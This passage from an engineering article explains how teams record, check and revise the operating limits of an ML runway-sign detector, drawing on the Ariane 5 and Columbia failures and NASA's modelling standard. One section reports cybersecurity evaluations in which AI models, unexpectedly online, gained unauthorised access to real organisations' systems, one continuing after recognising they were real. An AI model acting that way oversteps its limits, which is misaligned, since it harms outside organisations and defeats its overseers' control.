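For their descriptors, Lewis and colleagues chose JSON Schema, a language for describing what such a file must contain. A schema can require every entry to have a unit, an owner and a kind of support, and every speed to be in knots. Otherwise, a program that compared only the numbers would accept 30 metres per second, which is about 58 knots (author's calculation), as within the 30-knot limit.

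The program then needs rules that compare entries from different teams, since a schema only checks whether each entry is well formed. One such rule concerns the twelve answers. At 30 knots, the component has 1.22 seconds to confirm a sign, and an answer can be up to 0.1 seconds old:

image rate × (time available − age of an answer) ≥ 12

10 × (1.22 − 0.10) = 11.2

Only eleven complete answers arrive in time, so the check fails. Each team's entry is correct on its own. The hardware team delivers ten images a second, and its code discards answers older than 100 milliseconds. The model team tested twelve answers per approach, but it played the recordings back on a workstation, where no answer could arrive too late.

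The earlier hardware calculations showed that eleven answers are too few at a miss rate of 10%. This network misses only 4% of images, so it may well meet the target with eleven. But the record contains no evidence for that, because all 15,000 test approaches had twelve answers.

The simplest remedy is to replay the recordings without the twelfth answer and count the failures again. The model team can't skip this step, because the twelfth image is the closest to the sign and probably one of the easiest. The systems team also has to lower the highest acceptable true miss rate from 12.4% to 9.3%. With the same margin of 2.4 points, the limit in test becomes 6.9%, and the network still passes. These are the author's calculations, and they assume independent misses. The teams could also raise the image rate to 11 a second or lower the taxiing speed to 29 knots, but either change would affect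 other entries in the record.

After the automatic checks, the systems team runs the supplied test cases on the aircraft's own computer. Warden and colleagues recommend measuring accuracy on the final hardware and software with representative data, because the training data usually come from different equipment. Each score in the test cases needs an accepted range, because rounding on the aircraft could turn a score just above the detection threshold into a miss even when nothing is wrong. The cases should also include a black image, a frozen video and a low sun, so that the team can see whether the runtime detectors and the fallback respond.

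Such tests can settle disputes about which team is at fault. Warden and colleagues describe a supplier's speech-detection software running too slowly in a customer's device, either because the software itself is slow or because the customer's other programs leave it too little computing time. In their experience, the only practical way to find out which was to reproduce the customer's whole system in a simulator. If the supplier had delivered test cases with time limits, the customer could have run them with the other programs off and then on.

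Finally, the systems team rejects any number given without support. It would send the "max 38 ms" from the first section back to the hardware team, which might correct it to "38 ms, largest of 10,000 answers, measured at 25 °C".

### Whether anyone will read it

An engineer with a deadline may not read 21 entries and their attachments. Teams can also fill in a long form carelessly, producing a record that looks complete but that nobody has thought about.

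Lewis and colleagues' study is of limited help in judging how serious this problem is, because they collected examples of missing information, not of documents that people received and ignored. One data scientist did call having documentation for a data set "amazing", because it showed at once what was missing and how the parts related. But that is one person's account, and a list of limits is easier to put aside than a description of data, which a data scientist needs to start work.

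In their survey, only 5 of 10 software engineers and 2 of 5 people in operations or management rated the version of the training data as important. Yet a team needs that version to find out why a retrained network behaves differently. People may skip entries whose value becomes clear only after something goes wrong.

The objection justifies shortening the record for human readers, but not leaving entries out of the data file, because a program will check the hundredth entry as thoroughly as the first. The mismatch over the twelfth answer would be hard to spot by reading, since it depends on entries from different teams, but a one-line rule catches it. For human readers, the systems team can put a single page at the front listing the component's forbidden uses, the assumptions the reader has to keep true, and what the crew must do when the alert switches off.

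Warden and colleagues suggest a more radical way to shorten the handover: sealing the sensor and the network in one device with a very simple connection to the rest of the system. Their example is a person detector with three pins, two for power and one that signals whether someone is there. If one supplier delivered the sign detector's camera, computer and network as a single unit, the systems team would no longer have to reconcile image rates and number formats. The team would still need the conditions, the error rates and the known failures, and the supplier would need the detailed record for its own use.

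A systems team can also test whether people use its records by planting errors in practice copies, such as a wrong unit or a missing owner, and counting how many the receiving teams catch. If they caught all of 30 independent errors, the rule of three would give a 95% upper confidence bound of about 10% on their miss rate. A team that caught only half would need to move more of the checking into software.

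## Rechecking limits after a change or a reuse

A limit record describes one version of a component in one use. When either changes, the existing evidence may still support only some of the entries. Repeating every test after each change to the sign detector would be slow and expensive, so the teams need to know in advance which tests each change requires.

### What each change voids

| Change | Entries that lose their support | What to measure or prove again | Who must hear of it |
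|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained network | Miss rates, false confirmations, known failures, proofs about the network, the blur detector's miss rate | Misses by image and by approach, false confirmations, every proof, the blur detector on the new network's own failures | Systems and hardware teams |
| Quantised network | The same entries, plus the image rate and the accepted score ranges in the test cases | Recall in each condition as well as on average, proofs on the quantised file, timing | Systems and hardware teams |
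| New processor or library | Image rate, memory errors, proofs that assume a number format or an order of addition | Timing on a hot and fully loaded computer, scores on the supplied test cases, the affected proofs | Model and systems teams |
| New camera | Miss rates, false confirmations, conditions in pixels or brightness, the blur threshold | Complete sequences from the new camera, the blur detector with dirt on the new lens | Model and systems teams, mechanics |
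| New airports | Frequencies in the condition table, average error rates, the absence of confusable objects | Local frequencies, sequences from the new airports, false confirmations | Model and systems teams, crews |
| New confirmation rule | Highest acceptable miss rate per image, missed and false confirmations, the proof of the code | The binomial calculation, a recount of stored answers, the proof | Model and hardware teams |
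| New threshold in a runtime detector | Its miss rate, false-alarm rate and delay, and the share of approaches without an alert | Staged failures, false alarms per hour, whether the fallback still comes in time | Model team, crews |

Some entries stay valid after a change. Retraining doesn't affect the proof that the confirmation logic counts correctly, or the code that discards late answers. Lowering the score threshold for reporting a sign, for example from 0.5 to 0.4, doesn't affect proofs about the scores, but it changes both error rates. The model team has to measure those rates again even though the network file is the same.

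A better average doesn't make a retrained network safe to install. Suppose the old version missed the sign in 400 of 10,000 images and the new one misses it in 390. The new version finds the sign in 160 images where the old one missed it, but misses it in 150 where the old one found it. If those 150 images come from 15 approaches, ten from each, the component now fails on 15 approaches that it used to handle. That is about 180 in 10,000 approaches, or 90 times the target. The model team should therefore compare the two versions approach by approach.

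Correcting a failure can also make the test that revealed it unusable as evidence for an operating limit. If the network fails on one of 15,000 recorded approaches and the model team adds that approach to the training data, the next version will probably pass all 15,000. That result no longer supports the limit, because the team trained the network on the one case it had failed. The team needs new recordings to test whether the limit still holds.

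### A range that held on Ariane 4

Reusing an unchanged component can break a limit. According to the Ariane 501 Inquiry Board's *Ariane 5 Flight 501 Failure* (1996), the Ariane 5 rocket veered off course and broke up on 4 June 1996, about 40 seconds into its first flight sequence. The fault was in the inertial reference system, which measures the rocket's attitude and movement. Its software was practically the same as on the Ariane 4.

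One part of that software aligned the system's sensors before launch and kept running for about 40 seconds of flight. On Ariane 4, this let the launch team restart the countdown after a late hold without repeating an alignment that took 45 minutes or more. Ariane 5 had a different launch sequence and didn't need the feature, but the project kept it so that both rockets would have the same software.

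The alignment code converted a value related to horizontal velocity from a 64-bit floating-point number to a 16-bit signed integer, which can't exceed 32,767. On Ariane 5, horizontal velocity built up five times as fast as on Ariane 4. The value grew too large, the conversion failed, and the computer running the code shut down, as its specification required after any such error. The backup had the same software and had shut down for the same reason a fraction of a second earlier. The rocket's main computer then read the failed unit's diagnostic data as flight data and swung the engine nozzles to their extreme position.

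Engineers had analysed every operation that could cause this kind of error and found seven variables at risk. They protected only four, because protection added to the computer's workload and the project had set a maximum of 80%. They reasoned that the other three variables were either physically limited or had a large margin, but they were wrong about the horizontal value. The Ariane 501 Inquiry Board found no evidence that anyone had checked the three against trajectory data, and the partners had agreed to leave the Ariane 5 trajectory out of the system's requirements.

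A large margin in one use can disappear in another. If the value grew in proportion to horizontal velocity, any peak on Ariane 4 above 6,553, a fifth of the available range, would have been too large on Ariane 5 (author's calculation).

Partners at several contractual levels had jointly decided to leave three variables unprotected, but the source code contained no direct reference to their reasons. Given the amount of other documentation, the Board concluded that the assumption was "essentially obscured, though not deliberately, from any external review".

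Tests could still have exposed the error. The supplier tested the equipment rigorously for its physical environment but never with Ariane 5's countdown and trajectory, which the specification didn't include. In simulations of the whole flight control system, engineers replaced the two inertial units with software models, partly because they considered the real units fully qualified. The Board accepted their technical reasons but saw a definite risk in relying on the units' separate qualification or their previous use on Ariane 4.

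The Ariane 5 inquiry board recommended that engineers identify every implicit assumption the flight software makes about the values it receives and check each one against the equipment's restrictions on use. It also recommended including trajectory data in specifications and test requirements, and giving justification documents the same attention as code. The Board wanted every mission-critical device to have a "declaration of limitation" stating the restrictions that result from how it was built.

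The sign detector's record has a similar gap. It lists the top taxiing speed and the detection distance, but not the braking of 6 m/s² that also determines how much time the component has. Suppose an airline installs the unchanged component on an aircraft that can brake at only 5 m/s². Reaction and braking now take 70 of the 85 metres, which leaves 0.96 seconds instead of 1.22. With ten images a second and answers up to 0.1 seconds old:

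10 × (0.96 − 0.10) = 8.6

Only eight complete answers arrive in time, and the component still needs six detections. If misses are independent and occur at the recorded 4% rate, it would fail on about 31 approaches in 10,000, about 15 times its target. Checking file fingerprints would not reveal the problem, because every file would still match. (The aircraft is illustrative and the calculations are the author's own.) The systems team should add the braking and the pilot's reaction time to the record as assumptions.

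### A damage model outside its range

In both the Ariane 5 failure and the loss of the space shuttle Columbia in 2003, people relied on a conventional calculation outside the conditions in which it had worked. Neither case involved machine learning.

On 16 January 2003, about 82 seconds after lift-off, a large piece of insulating foam broke off Columbia's fuel tank and hit the left wing. While the shuttle was in orbit, engineers estimated the damage with Crater, an equation for how deeply debris penetrates the heat-resistant tiles on the shuttle's surface:

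depth = 0.0195 × (*L*/*d*)^0.45 × *d* × *ρ*^0.27 × (*V* − *V*₀)^(2/3) / (*S*^(1/4) × *T*^(1/6))

*L*, *d* and *ρ* are the debris's length, diameter and density. *V* is its impact speed at right angles to the surface, and *V*₀ is the speed needed to break the tile's coating. *S* and *T* are the tile's strength and density. For debris of the same shape, density and speed, the predicted depth is proportional to the diameter. The equation gives an answer for any diameter, but engineers had checked it only for small debris:

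| Input | Checked range | Columbia's debris |
|---|---|---|
| Length divided by diameter | 1 to 20 | 3.3 |
| Density | 1 to 3 pounds per cubic foot | 2.4 |
| Speed | Up to 810 feet per second | About 700 |
| Diameter | 0.4 to 2 inches | 6 inches |
| Volume | Up to 3 cubic inches | About 1,200 cubic inches |

The first three inputs are within range, so an engineer who checked only those would have found nothing wrong.

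The engineer who ran the model at Boeing's Houston office was trained and certified but had used Crater only twice before, and had reservations about applying it to such a large piece of foam. Boeing had just transferred the work to Houston from California, where more experienced colleagues had performed or overseen these analyses. The Houston engineer didn't consult them.

Crater predicted damage deeper than the tiles were thick. The team set this result aside, partly because Crater does not account for a denser layer at the bottom of each tile, and partly because it had overestimated the damage in tests with small debris. The second reason was weak, because an equation that overestimates damage from small debris may overestimate or underestimate it for a piece 400 times larger.

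The wing's leading edge is made of a different material, and the team assessed it with a similar equation calibrated with ice. The equation predicted penetration at impact angles above 15 degrees, and one possible path of the foam gave an angle of 21 degrees. The engineers judged that foam would do less damage than ice because foam is less dense. But the foam had made a hole in the leading edge. According to the investigators' synopsis, published by Spaceflight Now, the hole was large enough to let in superheated air when Columbia re-entered the atmosphere. The shuttle broke up and its crew died.

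The engineers did report Crater's limit, but on a slide where it was easy to miss. The slide's title described the test data as a sign of conservatism. Text at the bottom stated that the flight conditions were far outside the test database, with an estimated debris volume of 1,920 cubic inches, compared with 3 in the tests. The engineers took about 40 minutes to present their analysis to the mission's engineering support team. The mission managers then spent about three minutes on it and never heard all the assumptions and uncertainties. In findings reprinted by Spaceflight Now, the investigators later judged NASA's tools, including Crater, inadequate for evaluating debris damage.

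### What NASA now requires

Blattnig, Luckring and colleagues explain in *NASA Standard for Models and Simulations* that NASA formed a team after the Columbia accident to find lessons for the whole agency. One result was NASA-STD-7009, a standard for models and simulations. In an earlier edition, NASA set out to give decision makers two things that Columbia's managers had lacked: clear notice of any violation of a model's limits of operation, and easy access to a summary of those limits.

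The current edition of NASA's *Standard for Models and Simulations* (2024) distinguishes between a model's limits and its domain of validation. The limits are the widest bounds within which the model produces results. The domain of validation covers only the inputs for which those results agree well with reference data, such as measurements. Users can run a model outside its domain of validation but inside its limits, as happened with Crater. The sign detector's network could be misused in the same way.

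The standard also distinguishes a permissible use, which is a purpose for which an organisation formally allows the model, from a proposed use, which is a specific application that someone wants. A proposed use becomes an accepted use only if an assessment finds the model sufficient. If an engineer wanted to connect the sign detector to the automatic brakes, that would be a proposed use, and the record's "not for automatic braking" would rule it out until the systems team had carried out a new assessment.

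The standard requires teams to keep records of their models, and NASA interprets this to mean that teams must renew the records after any change to the model or to the real system it represents. Applied to Ariane 5, that rule would have required a new record because the rocket had changed, even though the software had not. Teams must also give a reason for every requirement they don't meet.

The standard has gaps, however. It is binding only where a programme's own directives require it, and programmes can adapt its 43 requirements with approval. An earlier edition didn't apply to models embedded in control software, so a network like the sign detector could have fallen outside it. According to a NASA handbook, the agency's software engineering rules cover those models instead. NASA (2026) has since drafted a handbook for the current edition, with a new appendix on use statements.

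### When the test environment isn't what the team assumed

A false assumption about a test can be dangerous even before anyone relies on the results. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) describes tests in which the company's models had to break into simulated computer systems. The instructions told the models that they had no internet access, but they did, because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with the outside company that provided the test environment. In three incidents, models gained unauthorised access to the systems of real organisations.

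Neither company had noticed the open connection. The earliest incidents dated from April 2026, but Anthropic found them only in July, when it reviewed 141,006 test runs after a similar incident at OpenAI. Six runs were involved, about 1 in 23,500 (author's calculation), so a team that judged the environment's isolation by the models' behaviour could have watched thousands of runs without seeing a problem. Trying to connect to the internet from each test machine would have been a much quicker check. Anthropic says carefully validating all access paths beforehand and monitoring the tests live would have helped it find the problem sooner.

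Anthropic's own assessment is that the incidents were closer to an operational failure than to a failure of the models' alignment, but it also reports that one model continued after recognising that the systems were real. Instructing a model to stay within a limit does not enforce that limit, so a limit record that lists "no internet access" should also include the team that blocks the connection and the date on which someone last tried to get through.

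### Updating limits from field data

Once the sign detector is in service, the systems team can compare its log with airport maps to find missed signs. Bennaceur, Rajbahadur and colleagues (2026), in *From Failure to Alignment*, propose a way to interpret such failures. They start from a relation used in requirements engineering:

*D*, *S* ⊨ *R*

If the assumptions *D* about the surroundings are true, a system that follows the specification *S* meets the requirement *R*. A failure is evidence that at least one of the three needs revision. The team first checks whether the failure happened within the intended ODD, then revises one or more of them and tests again.

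Bennaceur and colleagues tried this on a simulated car with automatic braking. The car failed to brake for some children, who appear small in the camera image. It also failed in extreme fog, which they took as a sign that the assumptions about visibility had been too loose. Their evidence comes from a simulator, so it doesn't show how well the method works with field data.

Low sun is outside the sign detector's ODD, so if the detector misses a sign in low sun, the systems team should ask why the alert was still on. If it misses a sign when all conditions are within their listed ranges, the model team may need to retrain the network or add a condition to the table.

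Tightening a limit should take little evidence. A component that just meets its target will miss two signs in 10,000 approaches on average, and will miss five or more about 5% of the time by chance (author's calculation). The teams shouldn't wait for a fifth miss before acting. If the first three all happened on wet pavement at night, the systems team should exclude that combination at once and investigate afterwards. Columbia's managers reversed the burden of proof by requiring engineers to show that the shuttle was unsafe before they could get images of the damaged wing. The engineers couldn't show this without the images.

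Widening a limit needs much more evidence. Suppose the model team wants to allow the sun as close as 20° to the camera's line of sight, instead of 25°. The alert is off between 20° and 25°, but the network can keep running in the background while the computer records its outputs. If the fleet makes 200 approaches a day and 2% of them fall in the new range, the team collects four a day. Showing that the network meets the target in the new range alone would take 15,000 approaches without a missed sign, which would take about ten years to collect.

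The systems team could accept a looser limit for the new range. After about a year, 1,500 approaches without a miss would support a limit of 2 in 1,000. Since the range makes up 2% of approaches, it would add up to 0.4 in 10,000 to the overall failure rate, a fifth of the target. The component would then have to fail on no more than about 1.6 in 10,000 of the other approaches, which takes about 18,400 failure-free approaches to show instead of 15,000. (The fleet is illustrative and the calculations are the author's own.)

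The systems team should withdraw a limit when failures exceed the target without a common cause, or when it finds that the original test was invalid. The component can sometimes stay in use, since the alert might still help some crews, but the team can no longer rely on it in the safety assessment, and crews need to know that.

Field data collected before a change describe the old version. A team that keeps a running count for each situation, as in the method of Herd and colleagues, has to start new counts after retraining.

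### Signs of an outdated record

Some warning signs can come from an automatic check of the log (the figures are illustrative and the calculations the author's own):

- **Frequencies:** The record allows for low sun on up to 12% of approaches. If the log shows 150 in the last 1,000, the mix of conditions has probably changed.
- **Silence:** The blur detector normally raises a false alarm every 200 hours. If it raises none in 1,000 hours, there is less than a 1% chance that this is luck, so it may have stopped working.

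Some changes need a person to notice them. An entry's owner may have left the company, or someone may have extended the expiry date without adding evidence. Crews may have started to ignore an alert that the safety assessment assumes they will obey.

The hardest warning sign to notice is an exceedance that has become routine. Foam hit the space shuttle on many flights, though its designers hadn't expected this, and managers came to treat the damage as a maintenance problem. In October 2002, a large piece broke off and hit one of the booster rockets. Managers approved the next launch partly because foam had caused no serious damage in 112 flights. By the rule of three, those flights support an upper limit on the rate of serious damage of only about 1 in 37 flights, and only if future flights resemble past ones (author's calculation). The sign detector's log should therefore count every exceedance,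 including the harmless ones, and the systems team should have to explain the count before renewing the record.
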